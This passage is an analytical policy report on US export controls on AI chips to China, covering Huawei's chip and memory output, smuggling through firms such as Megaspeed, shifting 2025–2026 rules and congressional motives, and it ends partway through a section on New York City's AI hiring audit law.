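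SMIC also has a lower yield, meaning that a smaller share of its chips work. Larger chips have lower yields because they are more likely to contain a flaw. If flaws fall at random, the chance that a chip has none is e^(−D × A), where D is the number of flaws per square centimetre and A is the chip's area. The Ascend 910C, Huawei's best chip of 2025, consisted of two pieces of about 6.65 square centimetres each, and the Ascend 950 uses two of about 4. Assuming 0.2 flaws per square centimetre, 26 per cent of the larger pieces would work and 45 per cent of the smaller ones. The smaller pieces would then provide 70 per cent more usable area from the same silicon, and Epoch AI thinks this is probably why Huawei shrank them.

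Few figures for actual yields are public. The *Financial Times* reported in February 2025 that the yield on Huawei's AI chips had risen to nearly 40 per cent, from about 20 per cent a year earlier. That figure may overstate what China could make alone at the time, because engineers who took apart a Huawei 910C found that TSMC had made its main pieces.

The other shortage, of high-bandwidth memory, is more severe for now. Chinese firms bought more than 10 million foreign stacks before the December 2024 controls took effect, enough for one to two million Ascend chips, and Epoch AI expects them to run out in 2026. Of the 1.5 million Ascends it predicts for this year, it expects only about 240,000 to have Chinese high-bandwidth memory and another 750,000 to use a slower kind of memory that Chinese factories can supply. If Huawei had only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output might stay at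 about 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028.

That estimate is based on computing power. Measured by memory speed, which matters more for running models, Huawei's total would rise from 1.4 per cent of Nvidia's in 2026 to 3.2 per cent in 2028. Epoch AI also expects Chinese memory production to grow quickly, led by the company CXMT.

Chinese chip companies are prospering. The AI chip designer Biren's revenue rose nearly 2,000 per cent in a year, to $183.9 million in the first half of 2026, which implies a starting figure of about $9 million (Hart, 2026, *China AI Chips Sales Surge 2000% as Huawei Leads Shift*). Deng (2026), in *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market*, expected Huawei and Cambricon to dominate sales of AI server chips in China. According to Chinese state media, SMIC's revenue reached a record $3.19 billion in the third quarter of 2026 (Ma, *SMIC's Q3 net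 profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*) and CXMT's was 613 per cent higher than a year earlier (Zhang, *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings*). But revenue is a poor guide to how many AI chips China can make. CXMT's chief executive attributed part of the rise in its revenue to higher memory prices during a shortage, and SMIC makes many chips that have nothing to do with AI.

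### How close Chinese models are

The gap between the two countries' models is much smaller than the gap in computing power. Stanford University's *AI Index 2026*, as quoted in the online statistics collection *US vs China*, puts the best American and Chinese models 2.7 percentage points apart, compared with 17.5 to 31.6 points in early 2023. The earlier figure is a range, so the two may come from different tests. At the end of 2026 the best Chinese models are some months behind the strongest public American ones, and the leading American companies also have stronger unreleased models.

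The controls may still have made a difference. Chinese developers had the A800, H800 and H20 for most of the period, as well as smuggled chips and chips rented abroad. They also learned to use less computing power. In written testimony to a House committee, Kyle Chan described how Chinese laboratories store a model's parameters as low-precision numbers so that it needs less memory. American laboratories do this too, but Chan thought that efficiency was much more central to Chinese research, "largely out of necessity". Some Chinese developers also use distillation, training a model on the outputs of a more advanced one. This helps them stay close behind the leading developers, but it works only while someone else has a more advanced model.

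Computing power also affects how many people a company can serve and how many experiments it can run, which a comparison of the best models does not show. When DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips, it could not complete a training run even with help from Huawei engineers, and it went back to Nvidia. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Ascend and Cambricon chips now run some of the best openly available models and that Chinese developers are starting to train others on domestic chips.

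### Two studies of cause and effect

None of these figures shows what would have happened without the controls. Two economic studies address that question, although one examines an earlier rule.

Liu and colleagues found that research spending rose by 49 per cent and patent applications by 41 per cent after the 2007 rule, results that bear on the argument about AI chips. Private firms accounted for most of the rise, and patents increased in unrelated fields as well as in the controlled ones. When Liu and colleagues paired each affected firm with a closely similar one, the rise in patents remained statistically significant but the rise in research spending did not.

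Liu and colleagues report that suppliers' patent applications rose more than fourfold, which is easy to misread because the base was only about 0.02 applications a year per firm. The increase was 0.07 per firm, or roughly 90 extra applications a year across the 1,321 suppliers. They also had to infer who supplied whom before 2014 from records that begin in that year.

A bigger difficulty is that replacing an AI chip differs from replacing most of the goods covered in 2007. A company that loses access to Nvidia's chips needs a factory that can make a substitute, and the United States and its allies also restrict the tools that factory would need. The 2007 study is good evidence that Chinese firms respond to controls with more research, but weak evidence that the research will succeed in this case.

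*Throwing sand in the chips* (Bonnet, Ciani and Zaurino, 2026), a paper from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, examines four sets of American chip controls that took effect between June 2020 and November 2023. It uses data on monthly exports of 32 kinds of semiconductor product from seven economies between January 2017 and August 2024. The method is a triple difference, which adds one more comparison to difference-in-differences.

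Suppose a country's exports of controlled tools to China rise from 100 to 180 while its exports of uncontrolled products to China rise from 100 to 120. The difference is 60, but part of it may come from growing demand for those tools everywhere. The same comparison for exports to the rest of the world estimates that part. If controlled tools rise there from 100 to 110 and uncontrolled products stay at 100, the difference is 10, so the estimated effect of the controls is 60 − 10 = 50.

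Bonnet and colleagues estimate that American exports of controlled chips to China fell by 21.6 to 36 per cent. American exports of chipmaking tools did not change significantly, but the other economies' exports of these tools rose by 66 per cent, worth about $11.45 billion a year. The increase was 139 per cent for the European Union and 65 per cent for Japan. Most of the increase came after the 2022 and 2023 rules, and it took about eight months to build up. Taiwan was the exception, as its exports fell by 38 per cent for tools and 26 per cent for chips.

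The rise in tool sales is the strongest evidence that the controls prompted China to build up its own industry, but the size of the rise is uncertain. The method cannot separate the effect of American controls from that of a Chinese subsidy that raised demand for exactly the controlled tools at the same time. When Bonnet and colleagues allowed for changes in Chinese demand across broader groups of products, the estimated rise shrank to about 37 per cent. Chinese firms also stockpiled tools because they expected Japan and the Netherlands to impose their own controls, as both did in 2023, so some of the rise may reflect earlier purchases rather than additional ones.

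The estimate for chips has a different weakness. Customs categories group the most advanced chips with ordinary ones. Many of Nvidia's chips also never appear in American export figures, because TSMC makes them in Taiwan. The fall in Taiwan's chip exports may therefore be partly a direct effect of the controls on Nvidia, though the study counts it as an effect on another country's trade.

Bonnet and colleagues also found that China's share of world chip production rose by up to 18 percentage points during 2023, when new factories that the state had planned for years began production. Their figures cover all chips, including older kinds that the controls do not restrict. They acknowledge that they cannot tell whether the controls achieved their purpose of holding back China's most advanced production. Their data end in August 2024, too early to show the effect of the memory controls.

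### What American firms have lost

Bonnet and colleagues convert the fall in American chip exports into an equivalent export tax. If a 1 per cent rise in price reduces sales by 5 per cent, an export tax of 4.3 per cent (21.6 ÷ 5) would cause a 21.6 per cent fall in sales. The larger estimate of the fall, 36 per cent, is equivalent to a tax of 7.2 per cent. These figures are averages over many kinds of chip, and for the best AI chips the controls have come much closer to a ban.

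Nvidia has lost the most. It sold almost $18 billion worth of H20s to China in little more than a year, and its share of the Chinese market is now zero, according to the headline of the Tom's Hardware report. Huawei expects about $12 billion in revenue from AI chips in 2026, some of which would otherwise have gone to Nvidia. But the United States is responsible for only part of this loss, because Beijing restricted imports of the H20 after Washington allowed them again in July 2025. Nvidia also received its normal price for most of the chips that smugglers later took to China. And as long as memory is scarce worldwide, Nvidia can usually find another buyer for a chip it cannot sell in China.

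Smaller American suppliers may have had more trouble finding other customers. Bonnet and colleagues cite a finding by Crosignani and colleagues that American firms lost profits, market value and jobs when their Chinese customers came under export controls. American toolmakers kept their sales to China but lost market share there as European and Japanese sales grew, so their loss was mostly potential growth.

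### Did the controls buy a lead or speed up a rival?

People who think the controls gave the United States a lead point first to computing power. In April 2024 Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, said the controls were "working" and that Chinese technology was years behind. Later figures support that claim. The United States has about seven times as much of the world's AI computing power as China, and Huawei's 2026 output is less than a twenty-fifth of Nvidia's. On this view, the controls on tools and memory matter even more than the controls on chips, because they limit what China can make however much it spends. Epoch AI calculates that even if China's memory factories expand faster than analysts expect, Huawei would make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, less than a fifth of what Nvidia is likely to make in 2028.

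Supporters also dispute the charge that the controls created China's chip industry, because China was trying to replace American chips long before October 2022. Beijing's Made in China 2025 plan set a target for Chinese firms to supply 70 per cent of the country's chips by 2025. The state's main chip fund spent about $20 billion in its first phase and began a second phase of $28 billion in 2019. The controls took away some of the foreign tools and parts China needed to succeed.

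The critics' best argument is that the controls gave Huawei customers, and it does not depend on Huawei having caught up. Before 2022 Beijing could pay for factories, but it could not easily make Chinese AI companies switch from Nvidia's better chips and more mature software to Huawei's. The controls made them switch. Chinese companies now have to run their models on Ascend chips and report the faults, which gives Huawei the kind of feedback that helped make Nvidia's software so good. Epoch AI, whose estimates the supporters rely on, thinks this could improve Huawei's chips faster than their specifications suggest, though it says the process has barely begun. René Haas, the chief executive of the chip designer Arm, warned in 2025 that controls force other ecosystems "to grow up". Once China has its own supply, Washington can no longer threaten to cut it off. The observers quoted in Ma's article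 on SMIC already call the shift to Chinese chips irreversible whatever the United States does, but they were speaking to a state newspaper.

Supporters and critics of the controls agree on most of the facts. Huawei's chips are several years behind Nvidia's, but its output is growing quickly. Many restricted chips reach China, and Chinese models are months behind American ones. American firms have lost sales. The two sides disagree about what China would have done without the controls and how far ahead to look when judging them.

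Beijing's restriction on H20 imports in 2025 shows why it is hard to know what China would have done without US controls. The restriction suggests that the Chinese government wants Chinese chips even when American ones are available, which supports the view that it would have pursued them anyway. But after three years of controls, Chinese officials had good reason to distrust any American supplier, so the restriction may be a result of the controls.

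An example with invented numbers illustrates why the time horizon matters. Suppose that without controls China would add 4 units of AI computing power this year, mostly foreign, and 20 per cent more each year after that. With controls it adds only 1 unit this year, but that amount grows by 60 per cent a year because Chinese factories expand. China then adds less each year for five years. In the sixth year it adds 10.5 units with controls and 10.0 without, and by the end of the eighth year its total is also higher, at 70 units against 66. If growth under the controls is 40 per cent instead of 60, China does not add more in a year with controls than without them until the tenth year.

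A supporter who expects 40 per cent and a critic who expects 60 would find it hard to prove each other wrong early on. In the third year China would add 2.0 units by the supporter's estimate and 2.6 by the critic's, a difference smaller than the uncertainty in Epoch AI's estimate of Huawei's share. They may also want different things from the policy. Someone who expects the most important AI systems to arrive before 2030 would accept a stronger Chinese industry in 2034 in return for a lead now, while someone who expects the competition to last decades would not.

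The coming year should be the best test yet of the memory controls. If Huawei has used up its stockpile of foreign memory, its output will depend on Chinese and smuggled memory, which Epoch AI expects to limit production. Yet Ma (2026), *China's chip push gains momentum as breakthroughs spread*, reports that Huawei has brought forward its next chip, the Ascend 960DT, by three quarters to early 2027. If Huawei can make that chip in large numbers, either Chinese memory production or smuggling has grown faster than Epoch AI expected.

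## US controls on AI chips for China: why they have been tightened and loosened

Between January 2025 and November 2026, American officials tightened controls on AI chips at least five times and loosened them at least four times. Estimates of Huawei's output and of smuggling did not rise and fall in the same way, so officials were probably responding to other things as well.

### The Diffusion Rule and the trade war

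On 13 January 2025, a week before Joe Biden left office, the Bureau of Industry and Security announced the AI Diffusion Rule. Until then, exporters had mainly needed licences to send advanced chips to China and other countries that worried US officials. The rule would have required licences for most of the world, to stop Chinese companies from buying through other countries. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*, eighteen allies and customers who placed small orders could still have bought freely. Most other countries could have imported roughly 50,000 H100s each by the end of 2027, plus whatever went to data centres that the Bureau had approved. The rule also controlled the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of some advanced unpublished models, according to the Bureau's *Public Information for Framework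 for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*.

On 13 May 2025, two days before exporters had to comply with most of the AI Diffusion Rule, the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule and would replace it. Companies and allied governments had protested against the rule, and President Trump was in Saudi Arabia that day, where Nvidia announced a large sale of AI chips.

By then the United States and China were in a trade war. *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, describes the sequence. In April Trump imposed very high tariffs, and China restricted exports of rare earths, metals needed for magnets and weapons. China stopped those exports altogether in mid-May, after the Commerce Department clarified its rules on Huawei's Ascend chips. Washington responded by restricting exports of chip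 design software and ethane, which is a raw material for plastics and has no obvious military importance. Under a deal the two governments made in June, China would license rare earths again, and the United States would lift its new restrictions and license sales of the H20, which it had controlled since April.

In August Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to pay the US government 15 per cent of their revenue from these sales to China. The payment was legally awkward because the Constitution forbids taxes on exports.

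The pattern repeated in the autumn of 2025. In late September the Bureau of Industry and Security extended its controls to subsidiaries of the Chinese companies on its lists. Two weeks later China announced a much wider licensing system for rare earths, and at the end of October both sides backed down. The Bureau suspended the rule on subsidiaries for a year, until 9 November 2026 (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025).

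In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could also sell China the H200, with 25 per cent going to the government. The H200's performance score is more than six times the H20's, and officials had previously presumed that they would refuse a licence for such a chip. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), published in the Federal Register on 15 January, they judge each application separately. The exporter must certify that American buyers have enough of the chips and that the Chinese orders will not use up factory capacity needed for American orders. An independent laboratory in the United States must also test the chips. Because TSMC makes the H200 in Taiwan, the chips must be imported for testing, which lets the government collect its 25 per cent as an import tariff and avoid the ban on export taxes.

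### A rule in force that nobody enforced

The Diffusion Rule was still on the books in November 2025, when Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO) whether the announcement that officials would not enforce it was itself a rule. If so, the Congressional Review Act required the agency to send the announcement to Congress, which could vote to overturn it.

On 12 May 2026 the GAO answered that it was. According to the law firm Pillsbury, the GAO reasoned that Commerce had told its staff to ignore the rule for everyone, rather than using its discretion in particular cases. Commerce had said its decision would have a "significant positive impact on the marketplace", and the GAO took this as confirmation that the decision affected parties outside the department. The GAO declined to review the plan to repeal the rule because Commerce had not yet carried it out.

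The decision could not force Commerce to enforce the rule. Congress could have overturned the non-enforcement only with Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses. Exporters were still exposed, since a later administration could in theory penalise them for breaking the rule at any time in the next five years. The non-enforcement was a clear case of what Holland calls forbearance.

On 31 May 2026 the Bureau confirmed that the 2023 licence requirement still applied to companies based in China, wherever their offices or data centres were. Scott Wise, in *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements*, says this removed an ambiguity caused by the retreat from the Diffusion Rule.

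### The Megaspeed affair

American officials suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents out computing power, of passing Nvidia chips to China. Chris McGuire's *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2026) summarises the *New York Times*'s findings about its origins. In October 2023 the Bureau stopped sales of advanced chips anywhere in the world to companies based in China. Three weeks later a holding company belonging to Alice Huang, a Megaspeed executive, transferred ownership of Megaspeed to a new Singapore company. Four days after that, Nvidia certified Megaspeed as a partner. At the end of 2023 Megaspeed had $5.7 million in cash and no record of running data centres, but it signed the Chinese company Alibaba as its main customer, raised billions of dollars and spent billions on chips. Sellers needed no licence because on paper the buyer was Singaporean.

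In early November 2026, newspapers reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had had a relationship with Alice Huang, whom American authorities suspect of spying for China. Beijing denies that she is a spy. *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties* (Nash, 2026) reports that Jensen Huang resigned within days and that Nvidia reinstated him on 23 November after Trump vouched for him.

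Huang told the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December that he probably became aware around 2025 that some chips might be reaching China, but did not know that Megaspeed was diverting them. A Justice Department official said the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia, according to *Newsweek*'s *Jensen Huang hearing* (2026). Senators repeatedly asked how many chips Megaspeed had received but did not get a number.

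### The November rules and the chip bills

On 16 November, less than a week after the resignation, the administration issued new rules. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes two main changes. Exporters now need a licence to supply a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will rent a large amount of computing power to companies based in China. They also need one to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the buyer is an American company. The rules also repealed most of the Diffusion Rule, which officials had stopped enforcing 18 months earlier.

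A "large amount" means a total performance score above 12 million. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the limit is about 760 H100s. The 2,048 H800s that DeepSeek reported using for its V3 model would score about 32 million, nearly three times the limit. A Chinese company could still rent 700 H100s in each of several separate data centres, which would be enough to run models for customers. But training a large model requires the chips to work together, and the rules add up the chips in data centres that operate as one, so linking these data centres for training would exceed the limit.

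Congress was working on its own restrictions. Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026) lists four bills:

- The AI Overwatch Act would give Congress more power over exports of advanced AI chips.
- The Chip Security Act would require companies to track where their chips are.
- The MATCH Act would press allied countries to restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking equipment for China.
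- The Remote Access Security Act would give the Commerce Department power over the renting of chips abroad.

In July congressional leaders moved to add three of these measures to the annual defence bill, and Beijing objected (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). On 3 December Tim Scott, chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval needed to add three export-control bills to it (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). The bills would bar sales to China of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, a generation newer than the H200, for at least 18 months. McGuire expected Congress to pass the measures by the end of the year. By 5 December neither house had held its final vote.

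### Aims, end dates and exemptions

The measures from these two years include few aims that anyone could check. Officials rarely said how far they wanted to hold China back. The H200 rule is the most precise, but its tests concern supplies to American buyers, and an exporter could pass all of them while China's computing power doubled. The November rules aim to stop Chinese companies from getting round the existing controls by renting chips, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), whose title uses the administration's name for AI. An auditor could check whether the rules achieve this by counting the chips Chinese companies rent.

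No measure sets conditions that China could meet to end the controls, as one would expect if officials want to deny it chips indefinitely. The only conditions were in the trade deals, and they concerned rare earths. The proposed Blackwell ban has a minimum length, unlike the satellite law of 1998, so Congress would have an occasion to review it.

The November rules do not restrict renting chips to run the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies. These systems have little military use, but the same chips could train a language model at night. The exemption therefore relies on data centres knowing what their tenants do. American companies may also still send chips to their own data centres in the five countries, as long as the exporter reports on them. These companies probably present less risk of diversion than a new firm in Singapore, but they are also Nvidia's biggest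 customers and would have objected most strongly to restrictions. An analyst would have predicted this second exemption whether they ranked buyers by risk or by political influence.

### Chip companies

Chip companies want fewer controls because the controls reduce their sales. In September, the Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI and Google, urged congressional leaders to keep the Chip Security Act out of the defence bill. The council wrote that "merely creating the impression" of government control over American technology does harm, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026). It was objecting to what the bill would express to foreign customers, regardless of the bill's effect on smuggling.

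Anthropic was the exception among the large AI companies. It sells AI models, not chips, and Chinese developers with less computing power are weaker competitors, so its position could come from security concerns, rent-seeking or both.

The companies gained a lot in 2025, when the Diffusion Rule lapsed and they were allowed to sell the H20 and H200 to China again. They gained less than they expected, because H200 sales to China made up under 1 per cent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the second quarter of 2026. The government's 25 per cent share of those sales was therefore worth less than 0.25 per cent of that revenue, so money cannot explain why officials kept the policy, whatever they hoped for in December 2025.

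### Who enforces the controls

*The U.S. Technology Fueling Russia's War in Ukraine*, published in December 2024 by the Democratic staff of the Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, called enforcement of export controls "a shadow of what it should be". The Bureau of Industry and Security had a budget of only $191 million and 11 export control officers in nine countries to check on foreign buyers, and its main computer systems dated from 2006. The staff also faulted the Bureau for not requiring chip companies to adopt any particular compliance procedures and for not imposing large fines.

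The subcommittee reported that funding for the Bureau's core work had stayed flat since 2010 after inflation. GAO's *Export Controls* (2025) found that the Bureau's funding had roughly doubled between 2013 and 2024, a rise of 52 per cent after inflation. Both can be right, because more than half of the Bureau's 182 new posts went to an office that protects American communications networks from foreign suppliers. Enforcement gained 76 posts. The branch that handles licences went from 217 posts to 218, while applications rose from about 20,000 a year to more than 40,000. In a March 2026 CSIS survey of semiconductor and technology companies, 56 per cent reported average waits of more than 180 days for a licence.

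The Bureau may be weak simply because it lacks money, but Congress can fund enforcement quickly when it wants to. Three weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, Congress gave the Bureau an extra $22 million, which paid for 57 temporary staff. The GAO found that the Bureau spent most of its new money in 2022 and 2023 on Russia and on the communications office. Congress made no comparable effort when the chip controls began in October 2022. Some of the staff hired for Russia also dealt with China, so the contrast is not complete.

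Many who voted on the controls may not have known how limited enforcement was. The Bureau made a long-term staffing plan in 2016, but the GAO found no mention of it in budget requests after the one for 2017. Officials could not say whether anyone had used the plan later, because the people who worked on it had left.

### Whether anyone in government has measured the effect

Government auditors have examined how officials wrote the chip rules, but not what the rules achieved. GAO's *Export Controls* (2024) describes how the Bureau consulted other agencies and answered companies' questions. GAO's 2025 report covers funding and staffing. The Senate subcommittee called the controls ineffective, but its evidence on China was mainly newspaper reports of smuggling, which cannot show how many more chips China would have had without controls.

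The closest thing to a public official estimate came in June 2025, when Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Bureau, told a House subcommittee that Huawei could make at most 200,000 Ascend chips that year. Epoch AI later estimated that it made 800,000. Intelligence agencies may have better figures that they keep secret, as the CIA did with its figures on the Soviet Union. But the senators who questioned Huang asked his company how many chips had leaked, which suggests that nobody had told them.

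Poor measurement lets officials ignore bad news by saying that nobody knows whether the controls work, but it does not mean that they adopted the controls only for show. CoCom's members never measured its effect either, yet some of them were serious about keeping technology from the Soviet Union.

### What toughness on China is worth in Congress

Chivvis and Miller (2023) counted bills and interviewed congressional staff from both parties for *The Role of Congress in U.S.-China Relations*, a Carnegie Endowment paper. The number of bills about China rose sixfold between the Congress that began in 2013 and the one that ended in early 2021. Mentions of China in the annual defence act rose from 32 in the 2018 version to 268 in the 2023 version. Most China bills that reached a vote passed with little or no debate. Staff described toughness on China as a way to show voters of either party that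 a member is pro-American, and members who preferred moderation feared looking weak.

This is good evidence that toughness carries little political risk. It is weaker evidence that members of Congress vote for tough bills because they are politically safe. China also became stronger and more aggressive in those years, and a Congress that cared only about security would have written more bills too. Chivvis and Miller acknowledge that they had to rely on what members say in public, and they think much of the legislation was necessary.

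Some conduct in 2026 was clearly position-taking. On 23 September, during a state visit by China's leader, Xi Jinping, and six weeks before the midterm elections, Senate Democrats held a news conference to demand votes on the chip bills. This could not speed up the bills, because Senate Republicans had already agreed to include them in the defence bill, which was stuck until after the elections. Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, accused Trump of handing China the technology it needed to win the AI race. The White House, which had dropped the Diffusion Rule a year earlier, replied that Trump had "the most rigorous export control regime in modern history".

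Schumer also sponsored the MATCH Act, so he may well have wanted both the credit and the result. The Republicans Tom Cotton, Jim Banks and Pete Ricketts wrote bills that would take decisions away from a president of their own party, who has punished disloyal Republicans before. That risk makes their support stronger evidence that they wanted the result. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved its version of the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to none in March, eight months before the scandal. House Speaker Mike Johnson spoke of a "developing consensus" only on 12 November, when support carried no political risk.

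The content of the Chip Security Act also fits an instrumental motive. The Bureau has too few officers to visit foreign data centres, and chips that report their own location would partly replace those visits. The act would put the cost on the companies, which suits legislators who do not want to raise the Bureau's budget. Someone would still have to read the reports and go to see why a chip had stopped sending them.

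### Controls as bargaining chips

CSIS argues that Washington has turned export controls into bargaining tools. The restriction on ethane supports this well, since it was clearly not a way of protecting military secrets. So does the pause after the October 2025 truce, when, by CSIS's account, the United States effectively stopped taking any export control action that might affect China. Reuters reported that the administration also refused to add dozens of Chinese companies to its trade blacklist. The Bureau's May 2026 guidance did not end this pause, because it restated a rule from 2023.

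Governments used export controls as bargaining chips before 2025, although CSIS says they never had. In 1982 Reagan lifted his ban on pipeline equipment in return for promises from his allies about gas and credit. In 2025, for the first time, Washington bargained over its controls with the country they were meant to hold back.

Using the controls to bargain with China is an instrumental motive, because officials expected China to change its conduct, and it did. But they wanted China to change its rare earth exports, whereas the controls' stated purpose was to limit its computing power. If officials hold a control in order to trade it, whether they keep it will depend on what China offers, and studies of Huawei's output will matter only if they change the terms of the deal.

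The deals have a reasonable defence. American factories, including those that make weapons, need rare earths, and allowing sales of the H20, a weak chip for training, in exchange for them could make the country safer. The defence is much weaker for the H200, which can train large models. CSIS also warns that allies will hesitate to restrict their own companies' sales if Washington may trade away the same restriction next month. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) similarly says that supply chain partners such as the Netherlands, Taiwan and Japan cannot plan around such policies. The warning is plausible because Japan and the Netherlands have already imposed controls at Washington's request, but neither has withdrawn them.

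The president and the Commerce Department did not always want the same thing, and the department's motives are hard to determine. The consumer advocacy group Public Citizen blames Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in *How Howard Lutnick's Commerce Department Mishandled the Nvidia Chip-Smuggling Scandal*, and Reuters reported that White House officials were discussing whether to remove him. When the Bureau announced the November rules, it stated that the Treasury and the National Security Council had written them. A fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) that he had never before seen the Bureau issue a rule it had not written. Agencies rarely announce that others did their work, so the statement suggests that the White House wanted to show that someone else was now in charge, or that the Bureau did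 not want to be blamed for the rules.

### The case for an instrumental reading of November

One can also read the November rules as a careful response to new information. The Megaspeed reports described a Singapore company with Chinese customers that bought chips without a licence and rented out computing power. The rules addressed both practices. They also restored limits on Chinese shell companies ordering chips from TSMC and Samsung, which had nothing to do with the scandal. Reuters had reported that Chinese AI companies were hurrying to rent Nvidia chips abroad before Washington could stop them, so it made sense to bring the rules into force first and take comments afterwards. McGuire, who worked on technology policy in Biden's National Security Council and favours strict controls, called the rules a positive step.

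The weakness of this reading is that officials already knew about renting. The scandal was news mainly to the public, as with satellites in 1998. The H200 rule of January 2026 required Chinese buyers to stop banned organisations from using the chips remotely (Morgan Lewis, *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips*, 2026). Officials had also known since at least 2025 that smugglers used Malaysia and Singapore, and dropping the Diffusion Rule had left both countries without a licence requirement.

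The controls still have at least one known gap. Anyone may sell advanced chips to a Chinese company's American affiliate without a licence, because a sale inside the United States is not an export. Megaspeed's main supplier was Aivres, the American affiliate of a Chinese server maker that Washington has blacklisted. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "do not sell" list in June 2025, but Megaspeed continued to receive chips from other companies, possibly including Aivres. Officials may need a new law to stop sales to such affiliates.

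Fairfield and Charman's arithmetic can be used to compare two possible motives for the November rules: denying China computing power and being seen to act. Suppose the two start with even odds. Timing within a week of the resignation might be 15 per cent likely if the motive was denial and 60 per cent likely if it was being seen to act, a ratio of 0.25. The careful drafting, which included a threshold that catches training and a repair that no newspaper was demanding, might be 60 and 20 per cent likely, a ratio of 3. The odds are then 0.25 × 3 = 0.75, or a 43 per cent chance that the motive was denial.

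But officials who finished complicated rules within a week of a scandal had probably started before it. The Information's *Nvidia's Next Headache* reports that White House officials were already giving congressional staff their comments on the chip measures in late October. If officials were also drafting the November rules by then, the scandal only hastened them, and the timing is weaker evidence. Using a ratio of 0.5 instead of 0.25 to reflect this brings the chance to 60 per cent. Drafts and emails would show when the work began, but nobody has published them.

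### What each reading predicts for 2027

If the controls are mainly a display, Congress will pass the chip bills and then lose interest. The Bureau will get few new officers, the route through American affiliates will stay open, and data centres that ignore the new rules will mostly go unpunished. An 18-month ban on Blackwell chips starting in December 2026 would run until June 2028, five months before a presidential election, and few legislators would want to be the ones who let it expire.

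If the motive is to deny China computing power, the first evidence should come early in the year. Companies can comment on the November rules until 19 January, and data centres that already rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies must have a licence by 17 February or risk losing future supplies. Officials with this motive would refuse some of those licences, add new countries to the list when smugglers move there, and find out how many chips leaked through Megaspeed. They would also be willing to loosen a control if they found that it was helping Huawei more than it was holding China back.

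If the US is using the controls to bargain with China, the next change will follow a meeting between the two governments or a new shortage of rare earths. The November rules would be the easiest to give up, because officials could suspend them for a year, as they did the rule on subsidiaries. A Blackwell ban in the defence act would leave Trump able to offer H200s but not the most valuable chips, which may be why Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) suggested that he might have to bargain with Congress first.

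The readings differ most in their predictions of what officials would do if China cut off rare earths again. If officials wanted to deny China computing power, they would keep the November rules and look for rare earths elsewhere. If they wanted something to trade, they would suspend the rules within weeks. If they cared most about looking firm, they would leave the rules in place and quietly approve more licences.

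## New York City's audit law for AI hiring tools

Estimates of what the chip controls achieved depend on guesses about smuggling, which leaves few public traces. New York City's Local Law 144, on AI in hiring, should be easier to judge because it requires employers to publish evidence about themselves on their websites. Researchers have searched for that evidence since the city began enforcing the law on 5 July 2023, and state auditors have examined the city's enforcement. They have learned a lot about the paperwork but very little about whether hiring has become fairer.

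### What employers have to do

The law covers automated tools that score, rank or sort people for hiring or promotion, such as software that ranks CVs. According to the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, an employer may not use such a tool in New York City unless an independent auditor has done a bias audit within the past year, testing the tool for differences by sex and race. Before using the tool, the employer must also post a summary of the results and tell applicants that it uses the tool. Applicants may ask for another kind of assessment, but the employer only has to provide one if another law, such as a disability law, requires it.

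Penalties run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024) points out that the law does not specify whether a violation means a tool, a job advertisement or an applicant. If it means a tool, an employer could pay at most $1,500 × 365 = $547,500 a year for each tool.

Local Law 144 does not prohibit biased tools. An employer whose software rejects far more women than men can comply by publishing the figures, although the employer may still be breaking federal law. The law is supposed to work indirectly, by letting applicants avoid employers with bad results, making employers worry about discrimination lawsuits, and leading software companies to compete to sell fairer tools.

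### How the rules narrowed the law

The City Council passed the law in November 2021 and left the department to write the detailed rules. According to CIO Dive, the department proposed rules in September 2022, revised them that December after a public hearing, and changed them again after a second hearing in January 2023. It also postponed the start twice.

The law applies to tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgement. Under the final rules, a tool does so only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached in other ways. Suppose two employers buy the same software. The law applies if an employer gives the software's score a weight of 36 per cent, an interview 34 per cent and a work sample 30 per cent. It does not apply if the other employer gives the score and the interview 35 per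 cent each, though an applicant to both firms could not tell them apart.

Wright and colleagues knew of no vendor selling a tool that takes over hiring completely, so almost every case depends on how much weight the employer says it gives the score. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier research on the public comments, which found that industry lobbying shaped this definition and helped keep age, disability and pregnancy out of the audits.

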